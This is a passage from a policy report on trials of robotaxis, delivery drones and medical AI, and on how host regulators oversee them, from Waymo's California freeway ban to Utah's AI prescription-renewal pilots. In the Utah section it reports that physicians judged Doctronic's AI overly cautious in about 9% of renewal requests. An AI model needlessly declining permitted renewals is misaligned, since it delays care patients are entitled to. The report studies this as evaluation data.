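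On November 11, 2026, the department used this power to bar Waymo from every freeway in California. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The department could act before an injury while letting Waymo's service continue on ordinary streets. Under the old rules, the department would have had to suspend a very large taxi service, negotiate, or wait.

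Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets as well. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's order had a national effect only because Waymo chose to extend the pause. A company that large has a reputation to protect and wants to use California's freeways again. A start-up with no plans to return to the state would have less reason to stop elsewhere.

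The Waymo case also shows a difficulty in lifting restrictions. Its cars had driven into construction zones on May 18 too. Waymo paused freeway trips nationwide, updated its software and resumed in late July, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Less than four months later, a similar incident happened despite those corrections and some earlier restrictions. The department now wants evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but the rules set no standard for that evidence. A host could ask for a track test with cones, workers and police cars in arrangements the developer has not seen, which would be harder to pass by fixing only what went wrong in the last incident.

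### What cities can see and do

City crews are the first to deal with a stalled robotaxi, even where the state gives the city little or no say over the vehicles. San Francisco can issue parking tickets, and it gave Waymo 8,309 between January 2025 and July 17, 2026, with fines totaling $957,008, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). That is about 15 tickets a day at an average of $115 each, which a company of Waymo's size can treat as a running cost. On most other matters, the city has to petition the state. When California drafted its new rules, SFMTA, the city's transport agency, could ask for changes to the wording but not insist on them.

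Complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials led the state legislature to pass a law in 2024 that gives emergency services more control over the cars. The 30-second limit on answering emergency calls took effect in July 2026. During the power cut the previous December, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor eventually demanded that Waymo's chief executive take the company's cars off the streets.

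When emergency officials order cars out of an area ("geofencing" in the rules), the company has two minutes to tell its fleet. The deadline applies only to the instruction, so the cars may take longer to leave, and a car stuck at a dead traffic signal may be unable to leave. In a power cut, the telephone line and the ability to move a car by hand would probably help more than geofencing. A fire department should set up the arrangement in advance, because a company has 30 business days to supply the details.

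California police officers can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a car with no driver to ticket appears to break a traffic law. The start date was July 1, 2026, according to both the regulation and the California DMV's memo to the industry, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The State Assembly's hearing paper incorrectly gives January 1.

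The notice carries no fine. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves it in the car or hands it to a company employee, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marked it as urgent. A company that fails to do so risks its permit. But the officer does not have to send the DMV a copy after a stop, so the DMV may never learn that a notice is missing. This is odd after Cruise, because the DMV is again relying on the developer to report its own failure. Police departments could fix this by sending the DMV a copy of every notice.

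Texas has had similar trouble. One Waymo car stopped in the road and blocked first responders, and Austin's authorities took their concerns to the company. In March 2026 another tried to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way, and in April one drove into floodwater in San Antonio, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes the state's authorization scheme, which requires a plan for emergency crews, as following cases in which robotaxis blocked first responders. But the legislature passed the law in 2025, so the spring 2026 incidents cannot have prompted it.

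Texas can amend, restrict, suspend or revoke an authorization, so on paper it has graduated sanctions too. It lacks the regular reports it would need to know when to use them, and relies more on complaints from the public.

Austin publishes a dashboard of incidents, while Houston told ABC13 that it has no such dashboard. In early June, Austin's showed one collision involving an autonomous vehicle so far that year. That seems low for a city where both Waymo and Tesla run robotaxis, and the city may not hear about most minor crashes. It could check by comparing its list with the crash reports that companies send to NHTSA. A city without the power to make rules can still record where, when and for how long each fire engine was blocked, and send that record to the state officials who can restrict the fleet.

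## Drone trials abroad and the response of host communities

Because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates drone flights in every American state, a developer that wanted different rules had to go abroad, and in the 2010s several did. Amazon flew drones in Canada and Britain, Alphabet's subsidiary Wing in Australia, and the Californian start-up Zipline in Rwanda.

### What kept commercial drones on the ground

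The pilot of a crewed aircraft has a legal duty to see and avoid other traffic. A drone has nobody on board to do that, so the FAA wanted a person on the ground to keep it in view. Someone can follow a small drone by eye for perhaps half a mile. Amazon planned to deliver over distances of ten miles or more, so the sight limit ruled out its delivery service but not the early testing.

The lack of a general FAA rule for commercial drones also hindered early testing. Until 2016 the agency approved them case by case. Some of the first approvals were for the Arctic, where there is little traffic. The FAA certified two models in July 2013, and ConocoPhillips used one of them to survey ice and marine mammals, according to the Department of Transportation. From September 2014, companies could also ask for an exemption under Section 333 of a 2012 law. In *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Dillingham (2015)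 told the Senate on behalf of Congress's audit office that the FAA had granted 48 of 684 applications by mid-March 2015. Many of the others were still awaiting a decision.

The government had also chosen six official test sites, but companies were slow to use them. The usual permit required a company to lease its drone to the site's operator, which could expose its designs. By March 2015, five of the sites had hosted a total of about 195 flights. One operator had found a partner country that could approve a test flight in ten days. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), the record of a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in March 2015, includes a further complaint from the engineering professor John Villasenor that the sites did not allow any flight that was both autonomous and out of sight. He said developers of that technology therefore had to test it indoors or overseas.

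### Amazon's field on the border

In July 2014, Amazon petitioned the FAA to let it fly drones outdoors on its own land near Seattle, below 400 feet and within sight (petition attached to the decision, FAA, 2015). Software would confine the drone to the site, and an observer could press a button to force it to land. Hobbyists could already fly very similar drones outdoors, but Amazon, as a business, could fly only indoors or in other countries.

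Five months later, Amazon was still waiting for the FAA's approval. On December 7, its head of public policy, Paul Misener, warned the FAA that without approval the company would be "forced to continue expanding our Prime Air R&D footprint abroad", according to Fortune's *Upset with regulations, Amazon warns it could move drone tests abroad* (2014). Amazon's answer to the FAA's request for more information has the same date, so the two are probably the same letter. If so, the FAA had spent part of those five months waiting for Amazon's reply.

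In March 2015 the Guardian revealed one of Amazon's foreign test sites, in British Columbia. According to the Guardian's description, quoted in Fortune (2015), the team there included a former NASA astronaut and the designer of the Boeing 787's wingtip. *Amazon Conducts Drone Testing in Canada While U.S. Laws Move Slowly* (Weiss, 2015) reported that the field was only about 2,000 feet from the US border.

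That distance leaves little doubt about Amazon's motive. The weather is the same on both sides of the border, and Amazon's laboratory was in Seattle. If Canada had applied American rules at the American pace, Amazon would have had no obvious reason to cross. This was a clearer case of jurisdiction shopping than Uber's move to Arizona, although Amazon behaved better than Uber because it applied for permission at home and did not fly there without it.

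However, Amazon was not looking for a place without oversight. Dillingham compared the rules of Australia, Canada, France and Britain and found that all four generally required commercial drones to stay within sight, as the United States did. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (2016) later released Amazon's British permissions after a freedom of information request, and their conditions are close to the American ones.

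| Condition | United States, April 2015 | Britain, September 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | One Amazon design under 25 kg | Any experimental drone up to 30 kg |
| Sight | Pilot and an observer must both see the drone | Pilot must see the drone, with an observer to help, up to 500 metres away |
| Maximum height | 400 feet | 400 feet |
| Distance from uninvolved people | 500 feet (152 metres), unless barriers protect them | 50 metres, or 30 at take-off and landing |
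| Pilot | Must hold a pilot certificate | Amazon chooses |
| Duration | Two years | One year |

The difference in the first row was probably the most important to Amazon. Amazon wrote in its petition that it had tested eighth- and ninth-generation drones in the previous five months, which suggests a new generation every two or three months. The exemption took nine months, long enough for three or four generations, and any other design needed a new petition or an amendment. The FAA had given Amazon a separate approval on March 19, 2015, but Misener told the Senate committee five days later that it covered a drone the company no longer flew. He also said Amazon had never waited more than one or two months for approval abroad.

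A regulator can approve a whole class of drones, as Britain did, and keep its other conditions strict. But a new design may fly worse than the last one, and officials would have no review in which to notice. After any alteration that affected how the drone flew, the FAA required Amazon to make a test flight at least 500 feet from other people before resuming normal testing. A host that approves a whole class could help address the risk by requiring the same flight after every design change.

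People living near these trials could find out very little about them. Amazon kept the Canadian location secret, and the FAA let it describe its drone in a confidential filing. The British regulator blacked out the site and other details, partly because it thought competitors might exploit them. The American process was slow, but it did allow comments on the petition. Nine people and organisations responded, and five opposed it.

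### Whether the threat to leave moved the rule

The FAA began to move faster on the day of the Senate hearing, when it announced that companies with an exemption could fly below 200 feet without first clearing each location with air traffic officials. It granted Amazon's exemption two weeks later. In June, Misener told the House of Representatives that the FAA had streamlined its approvals and that Amazon was testing in the United States as well as abroad (*Testimony of Paul Misener*, 2015).

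Amazon's threat may have helped, but hundreds of other companies were in the same queue. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, Amazon's home state, said at the hearing that many senators had heard from companies that had moved research or testing overseas. The exemption letter also seems routine. The FAA found Amazon's case similar "in all material respects" to four it had already approved and described the purpose as aerial data collection, although Amazon had asked to test delivery drones.

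The FAA proposed the sight limit for small commercial drones in February 2015 and kept it in the final rule, Part 107, issued in June 2016, although Misener had criticised it before both the Senate and the House. The FAA's *Summary of Small Unmanned Aircraft Rule (Part 107)* (2016) outlines the rule. A company can ask for a waiver of the limit, but eCFR's *List of regulations subject to waiver* excludes flights that carry other people's property for payment, which is what most delivery companies do.

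Margaret Gilligan, the FAA's head of aviation safety, gave the senators two reasons for caution. American airspace was more complex than Europe's, with more private flying at low altitude, and nobody had yet set a standard for equipment that would let a drone sense and avoid other aircraft. The first reason has some force even over a private field in the countryside, where crop dusters fly low. Their pilots' association opposed Amazon's petition because its members depend on other pilots to see them.

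A month after Part 107, Britain went further. According to Amazon's *New Programme Will Explore the Safe Use of Drones for Delivery* (2016), it allowed the company to explore flying drones beyond the operator's sight in rural and suburban areas, test how well their sensors avoided obstacles, and have one person operate several drones. The British regulator planned to use the results in its own policy, so it expected to benefit from hosting the trials. The terms of the 2016 permission are unclear, because the permissions the regulator released that September date from 2015 and still required someone, in some cases an observer posted away from the pilot, to keep the drone in view. Amazon made its first delivery to a British customer that December and did not start delivering to Americans until 2022.

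The threat therefore probably sped up the permits without changing the line-of-sight safety limit. A home regulator could reasonably be satisfied with that result. The FAA could issue permits faster without accepting more danger, but the limit existed because of a technical problem that nobody had solved.

Misener also asked Congress to bar states and localities from regulating any drone that the FAA had authorized. One set of national rules would be simpler for a delivery company, but it would leave residents with only one authority to complain to. In Australia, residents living under a delivery trial found that the national authority they turned to did not deal with their problem.

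### Noise over Canberra

Wing ran a delivery trial in Bonython, a southern suburb of Canberra, from mid-2018 to early 2019. Customers ordered food or pharmacy goods through an app, and a drone lowered the parcel into the garden on a line. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority had approved the flights after considering the danger to people and other aircraft. Some residents objected strongly, mainly to the high-pitched noise, and formed a group called Bonython Against Drones.

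Residents had trouble finding out who was responsible for drone noise. The aviation authority dealt with safety. The territory government could act against a noisy building site but had no power over aircraft. The federal infrastructure department administered aircraft noise regulations, but these were written with aeroplanes in mind, and the department apparently did not apply them to Wing's drones until people complained. An inquiry by the territory's Legislative Assembly concluded in July 2019 that drone noise was the federal government's responsibility.

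Wing had the safety approval it needed, and there is no sign that it chose Canberra because of the gap in noise rules. A developer can benefit from a missing rule without knowing it is missing. Officials could also easily overlook the gap, because noise problems do not appear in crash reports.

Noise also falls unevenly. Suppose a depot makes 100 deliveries a day, which means 200 flights, counting returns. If the drones are split evenly among eight routes, a household under one of them near the depot hears 25 flights a day, while a customer at the far end may hear only the drone that brings their own order. A survey of customers or an average across the suburb would miss the households most affected. A host should measure noise at the houses nearest the depot, preferably before the trial starts.

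After the inquiry, the infrastructure department reviewed its regulations. Delivery drones in Australia now need noise approval from the department and safety approval from the aviation authority, while most small drones are exempt. Wing also developed quieter propellers. It might have done so sooner if asked, though the engineering may have taken time.

The same question had come up in Amazon's case before any drone flew. One commenter wanted the FAA to refuse commercial drones until they were much quieter, but the agency decided that Amazon's did not need noise certification. That was reasonable for isolated private land but would have been much less so for a suburb. None of the published conditions in Amazon's British permissions mentions noise. The American system has the advantage that one agency handles both noise and safety. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for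 Drone Operations* now covers how residents can take part in its reviews.

Before a host approves a trial, it can list the ways the trial might harm people who never agreed to it, including injury, noise and loss of privacy, and name an official with the power to restrict the flights for each harm. In Canberra, this would have shown that no official could restrict the flights because of noise.

### Rwanda's invitation

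Rwanda had its own use for drones because its hospitals needed blood at short notice, and delivery by road through the hills could take hours. The hospitals could not just keep more in stock, because blood expires and a small hospital cannot predict which types it will need. A central store with fast delivery reduces shortages and waste. The government signed a contract with Zipline, and the service began in October 2016, four months after the FAA had confirmed its rule that drones must stay within the operator's sight. Zipline's small fixed-wing drones fly to a hospital far out of the operator's view, drop a box by parachute and return to base.

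In 2018 Rwanda adopted performance-based drone rules that it had developed with the World Economic Forum. Such rules set the level of safety that a particular mission must reach, whereas ordinary rules prescribe a method, such as keeping the drone in sight. The operator has to show how it will reach that level, perhaps with fixed routes, backup systems and a link to air traffic control. Misener had asked Congress for rules of this kind, and had argued that blanket bans on flights at night or beyond the operator's sight made no sense.

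Such rules let a regulator approve a machine that nobody had imagined when the rules were written. They are also harder for officials to apply, because officials have to judge the operator's evidence, as California's now do with a safety case. This is more difficult in a small country where the operator may employ most of the people who understand the system.

The best evidence of what Rwanda gained comes from *Effect of unmanned aerial vehicle (drone) delivery on blood product delivery time and wastage in Rwanda* (Nisingizwe, Ndishimye and colleagues, The Lancet Global Health, 2022). The researchers examined 12,733 orders of blood products that Zipline delivered between March 2017 and the end of 2019, or about 12 a day. About 43% were emergencies. The average delivery took 50 minutes. They estimated that road delivery would have taken 79 minutes longer based on the health system's figures,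 and 98 minutes longer based on Google Maps. Individual hospitals saved between three minutes and three and a half hours, depending on the distance and the roads.

The researchers also tracked how much blood expired unused at 20 health facilities before and after the drones arrived. Afterwards, about seven fewer units expired each month, a fall of 67% after a year. This implies that about 11 units a month would otherwise have expired.

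The time savings are convincing because they are large, even though the road times are estimates. The result on waste is less certain because the study compared the facilities with their own past, and some other improvement in how hospitals managed blood could explain part of the fall in waste. The study also did not measure whether more patients survived, which is presumably what Rwanda cared about most.

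Asking whether Zipline would have gone to Rwanda under American rules has the same weakness as in the case of California's truck ban, because those rules would not have allowed the service at all. A fairer test is to suppose that both countries had allowed such flights on equally strict terms. Zipline would probably still have gone to Rwanda, which had slow roads, hospitals with small stocks of blood, and one national customer that could sign for all the hospitals. Rwanda's permission made the service possible, but the need for it and most of its benefits were local. Amazon, by contrast, was using a Canadian field to prepare a service for customers elsewhere.

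Rwanda was also in a stronger position than most hosts because it was paying. If the service was poor, the government could withhold money or end the contract, as well as withdraw permission to fly. But a government that buys a service and promotes it abroad as a national success may be reluctant to find fault with it. An aviation authority independent of the health ministry would reduce that risk. Patient consent was less of an issue than in a trial of a new treatment, since the blood was the same however it arrived. People under the flight paths had no more individual choice than the residents of Bonython.

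### Ukraine's wartime offer

Ukraine offers foreign companies test conditions that no peacetime host can, including an enemy that jams radio signals and returns fire. In July 2025 Brave1, a state-backed defence technology organisation, launched a scheme called Test in Ukraine. A company sends its drones or other weapons, trains Ukrainian crews remotely, and receives a report on how the equipment performed. Companies would want this even if every country had the same rules, so it is mostly not jurisdiction shopping. But oversight is difficult, because the host urgently needs weapons that work, and civilians near the front may have no way of knowing that a system is experimental. The company's home government still controls the export, and could license it on condition that the company hands over every failure report and promptly discloses any harm to civilians. Otherwise the main record of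 the trial may be the report that Ukraine, a potential customer, sends to the manufacturer.

### The American rule for flight beyond sight

In the United States, a delivery company still needs individual permission to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. In 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a general rule and 16 months after the proposal to finish it. The agency published the proposal, known as Part 108, on August 7, 2025, almost a year late, which made the final rule due on December 7, 2026. On December 3 the rule was still under White House review, which had begun on July 10 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

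The hardest dispute is the one crop-dusting pilots raised in 2014. The FAA's exemption required Amazon's drones to give way to every crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to give way to the drone. The drone would still have to give way in some places, including near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Pilots can hardly give way to a small drone too far away to see, so in practice the rule would push owners of older aircraft to buy a transmitter that drones can detect. This would probably make collisions less likely, but people who gain nothing from drone delivery would bear part of its cost. The FAA reopened public comment on the question in January 2026, and Congress's audit office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

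Badgi (2026) argues in *Beyond Line of Sight* that American leadership in the technology will depend on getting this safety system right. Aviation Week's *Waypoint* reports that industry officials regard the rule as only a starting point for large-scale commercial service.

Companies brought their drone trials back to the United States without waiting for the rule. The FAA ran a national pilot programme from 2017 to 2020 and a successor that ended in 2025. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the successor's second phase will study drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. Zipline began flying medical supplies in North Carolina in 2020, during the pandemic, and Wing and Amazon now deliver to American customers too.

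Drone developers probably returned to the United States because of the size of its market and the FAA's greater willingness to grant individual permissions. Part 108 cannot have brought them back, because it is not yet in force. Zipline kept serving Rwanda when it expanded to the United States, because Rwandan hospitals were customers and still needed blood. A host country that offers only a quick permit has less to keep a developer there once the developer's home regulator starts granting permits faster.

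## Where medical AI is tried on patients, and under whose rules

Zipline's drones changed only how blood reached Rwandan patients, whereas medical AI can change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Medicine also has older protections for people in trials than road or air transport does. Before a study of an unproven treatment starts, an independent ethics committee normally reviews it, and each patient agrees to take part after hearing the risks. A clinic can ask for this consent because, unlike a robotaxi company, it knows whom its trial affects.

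A developer can escape these protections by going to a country that enforces them weakly. But it will usually want to sell the product at home later, and the regulator there can refuse evidence from a study that treated people badly.

### How American rules follow a study abroad

The FDA's rule on foreign device studies (21 CFR 812.28) covers studies that began on or after February 21, 2019. In the earlier example of a developer that tests a tuberculosis X-ray program in a poor country, the rule applies once the developer uses that study to support an American application to sell the program or run another trial.

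The developer must first state that the study followed good clinical practice, an international standard for running trials. Under the rule, this means an independent ethics committee approved the study before it began and kept it under review, and patients freely gave documented consent. There is a narrow exception for life-threatening situations.

The developer then has to support that statement. Lower-risk devices need less paperwork, but for a device that could seriously harm patients, the developer must name the investigators, clinics and ethics committee, and describe how staff obtained consent, what patients received for taking part and how the company monitored the sites. It must also explain any difference between the device it tested and the one it wants to sell. California requires less information about the software used in truck test miles driven outside the state.

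The FDA must also be able to check the data, by inspecting the site or by other means. If a company seeks approval for a high-risk device on foreign data alone, a separate rule requires the data to apply to American patients and medical practice. This can be an obstacle, because the same program's alarms are less often right where the disease is rarer. Suppose the tuberculosis program catches 90% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. Where one patient in ten has the disease, half of its alarms are right. Where one in a thousand has it, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right.

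A developer can ask for a waiver of the rule, and the FDA may accept a study that doesn't meet it if the agency believes the data are credible and the patients were adequately protected. Even so, a developer that skips the consent forms saves very little money and risks ending up with a study it can't use.

The FDA's present rule does not require a company to keep the device available where it was tested. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki asks sponsors to arrange, before a trial starts, for participants to keep receiving a treatment that has helped them if they still need it. The FDA's earlier rule for high-risk devices referred to the declaration, but the present one relies on good clinical practice instead. A company can therefore comply with the rule, withdraw the device after the trial, and sell it only in richer countries.

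### Trials the rule does not reach

Some medical software is not legally a device. In 2016 Congress excluded certain programs that give recommendations to a health professional, provided the professional can independently review the reasons for each recommendation. Programs that analyse medical images are still devices, so the tuberculosis program counts as one, while an assistant that comments on a doctor's notes may not.

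A developer may also never send its results to the FDA, perhaps because it wants only the local market or wants to improve the product before a later study that it does submit. Calling the work a "pilot" or "quality improvement" can help keep it outside American research rules. Those rules generally cover systematic work meant to produce generalizable knowledge, and a clinic that tries new software on its patients can say it only wants to improve its service. A host should judge the work by what happens to the patients, whatever the contract calls it. The work is a field trial if an unfinished system influences their care and the developer learns from the results.

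### Ethics dumping and three trials abroad

Research counts as ethics dumping only if the home jurisdiction would have refused it and the people studied had weaker protection where it took place. *Ethics Dumping*, a 2018 collection edited by Schroeder, Cook and colleagues, gives the example of American-funded trials of cervical cancer screening in India. Women in the comparison groups got no screening, although it was standard care in the United States. Neither poverty in the host country nor a quick approval is enough to meet the definition.

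**Google's eye screening in Thailand.** Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and some 1,500 ophthalmologists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read the pictures. Google's system could read them in minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor, Hersch and colleagues, 2020) is a study of its use in 11 Thai clinics.

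The system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly. If a nurse takes one picture of each eye and failures are equally common in both eyes, 38% of patients would have at least one unusable picture if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster in the same patients and rooms, so the real share would be lower, but still above a fifth. The original protocol sent these patients to a specialist at another facility, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining because of the travel.

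Laboratory tests on good images had not revealed these problems, which is a sound reason to run a field trial. In a later study of 7,651 patients in Thailand (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022), the system caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists.

Google's testing in Thailand was not ethics dumping, since the United States was willing to allow such research. The FDA had authorized a rival's autonomous eye-screening system in April 2018, after an American trial. The shortage of specialists is enough to explain the choice of Thailand. In 2024 Google licensed its model to partners in Thailand and India, which planned to provide six million free screenings across the two countries over ten years, so Thai patients stand to share in the benefit.

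Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its assistant, AI Consult, used an OpenAI model to check clinicians' notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician made the final decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compares clinicians who had the tool with those who did not. Independent physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits.

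Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They avoided about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, which implies that the raters found such an error in roughly a third of visits without the tool. The effect on health is less clear. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others did not feel better, a difference that could easily be chance. The raters also worked from written records, so they may have mistaken better note-taking for better care. OpenAI helped to run the study and had an interest in the result.

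The study was described as quality improvement, but a Kenyan ethics committee reviewed it. An American clinic could have tried a similar assistant, since a clinician decides what to do with the advice. Penda's clinics were a sensible site because Penda had built the tool for them. Penda can keep using the tool as long as it can afford an adequate model.

**Babylon in Rwanda.** The British company Babylon launched a telephone health service in Rwanda in 2016 under the name Babyl. In 2020 it signed a ten-year agreement with the government. More than two million of Rwanda's roughly 13 million people registered. Nurses and doctors handled the consultations, and the service added AI triage only in late 2021.

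Babylon collapsed in 2023, and its Rwandan service closed with it, less than four years into the agreement. Patients had to return to the clinics the service was meant to relieve. Babylon already treated National Health Service patients in London, so this was not research that Britain had refused, and Rwanda wanted the service because it was short of doctors. The problem was the interruption in care, which ethics committees are not set up to prevent because they review studies rather than company finances. A host country could require the company to set aside enough money to run the service for six months if the company fails, and to hand over patient records in a form that local clinics can read.

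### What Utah agreed not to enforce

In the Thai, Kenyan and Rwandan cases, a health worker stayed between the AI system and the patient. Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic is meant to remove that person. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the pilot in January as the first state-approved programme in the United States to let an AI system legally take part in medical decisions on prescription renewals.

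A patient confirms their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The roughly 190 drugs it can renew include antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners.

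The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms for Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against the company for practising without a licence when the AI does this. It set aside some telehealth rules, including a duty to give patients their medical records. It also agreed not to discipline doctors for unprofessional conduct merely because they are the named prescriber on renewals the AI decided, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient.

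A physician's name is on each order, but the agreement removes one of the main ways of holding that physician to account. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* nevertheless assures patients that an accountable physician stands behind every order and that professional licensing standards are "untouched". Patients can still sue, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or cover claims itself. Federal, privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply.

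The agreement requires notice and consent, but not approval by a research ethics committee. Practising clinicians reviewed the proposal instead. Their review may have been thorough, but checking that a drug list is safe does not establish whether patients understand that they are part of an experiment, which an ethics committee would check.

### How human review shrinks

Utah has since approved other pilots on a similar plan. Legion Health's pilot renews prescriptions for psychiatric maintenance drugs, and TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* gives its thresholds. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's system goes further and can issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

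| Pilot | Doctor reviews before issue | Doctor reviews after issue | Later review | Agreement with doctors needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Samples, and audits after incidents | More than 98%, then 99% |
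| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | 500 patients | A sample each week | At least 95% |

The table's timing for checks on Nolla comes from ASCO AI in Oncology. In its own answers, the state describes less frequent checks, with weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly samples in the third. It also says that two independent physicians must approve each early prescription, and that the system must not have missed any condition that should make it stop.

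The change to Doctronic's first stage is a substantial improvement. Under the original terms, the system could have started renewing blood thinners automatically after a first stage in which all 250 patients had high blood pressure. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if the new groups match these classes, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before every group has passed the first stage. The office also removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug.

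Even so, 250 cases reveal little about rare errors. By the same arithmetic as for truck miles, 250 renewals without a serious mistake show only that such mistakes probably happen less than once in 83 renewals. The final stage is even worse at finding them. If the system makes one serious error in every 1,000 renewals and issues 10,000, it will make about ten. A 5% random sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. A host could improve the odds at no extra cost by taking more of its sample from drugs where a mistake is dangerous. Complaints and reports from pharmacists, who can send any renewal to a doctor, would find some of the rest.

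### What the first months showed

Doctronic itself ran the best test of the system before launch. It compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits and found that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and the leading diagnosis in 81%. Urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for years. According to TechRepublic's summary, a March analysis in JAMA Health Forum credited Utah with meaningful guardrails but criticized the limited evidence before deployment and called for independent evaluation.

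Results from the first five months came out in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the others, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two was satisfied in 97% of cases.

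The 97% figure is a lenient measure because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approves. When the first doctor objected, the second agreed with the AI about two-thirds of the time, which suggests that many of the first objections were matters of judgment. But in about 3% of recommended renewals, neither doctor was satisfied with the information the AI had collected, and without advance review those prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy. Neither figure would meet the 98% that Utah set for Legion, though the two companies may not measure agreement in the same way.

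Physicians thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription, or about 9% of all requests. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would spare some patients a needless delay, but it would also make the earlier results a less reliable guide to the system's performance, since it would approve some requests that the old version would have declined as doubtful. A regulator should require a new round of advance review after any such change.

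The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, describes clinicians as agreeing with the AI as often as with each other. About three months after launch, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it had found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

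### What doctors and the federal government said

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. In their letter, they warned that automatic renewals might miss side effects and drug interactions. Alan Smith, who heads the board, said he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from news reports in January, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

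The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that a physician was still approving every renewal, so patients were already getting the ordinary standard of care. This was a good answer about the first stage, but the board was also worried about what came after it. The department also reminded the board that its role was advisory and, in a footnote, accused the members of sidestepping the open meetings law by writing outside a public meeting.

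The protest still had some effect. The board now has a working group that sees new proposals. The state's slides list changes to the pilot that include third-party checks of Doctronic's data, clearer terms on liability and better access to health records. Access to records had been a weak point. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's record from an in-person provider. Without that record, the system can ask whether a patient has had a recommended blood test, but the patient may not know that the result was bad.

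Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones, and the federal position is less settled. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves open whether the software is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe. Doctronic's executives consider their system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

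The 2016 exclusion for software that advises professionals would be hard to apply once the system sends a renewal to a pharmacy before any doctor has seen it. If the software is an experimental device, federal rules would normally require ethics committee review as well as consent. A Thai patient in a study meant for the FDA could then have stronger formal protection than a patient in Salt Lake City. Utah could at least check whether Doctronic has any federal permission it needs, because the agreement requires the company to obtain that permission and show it to the state on request.

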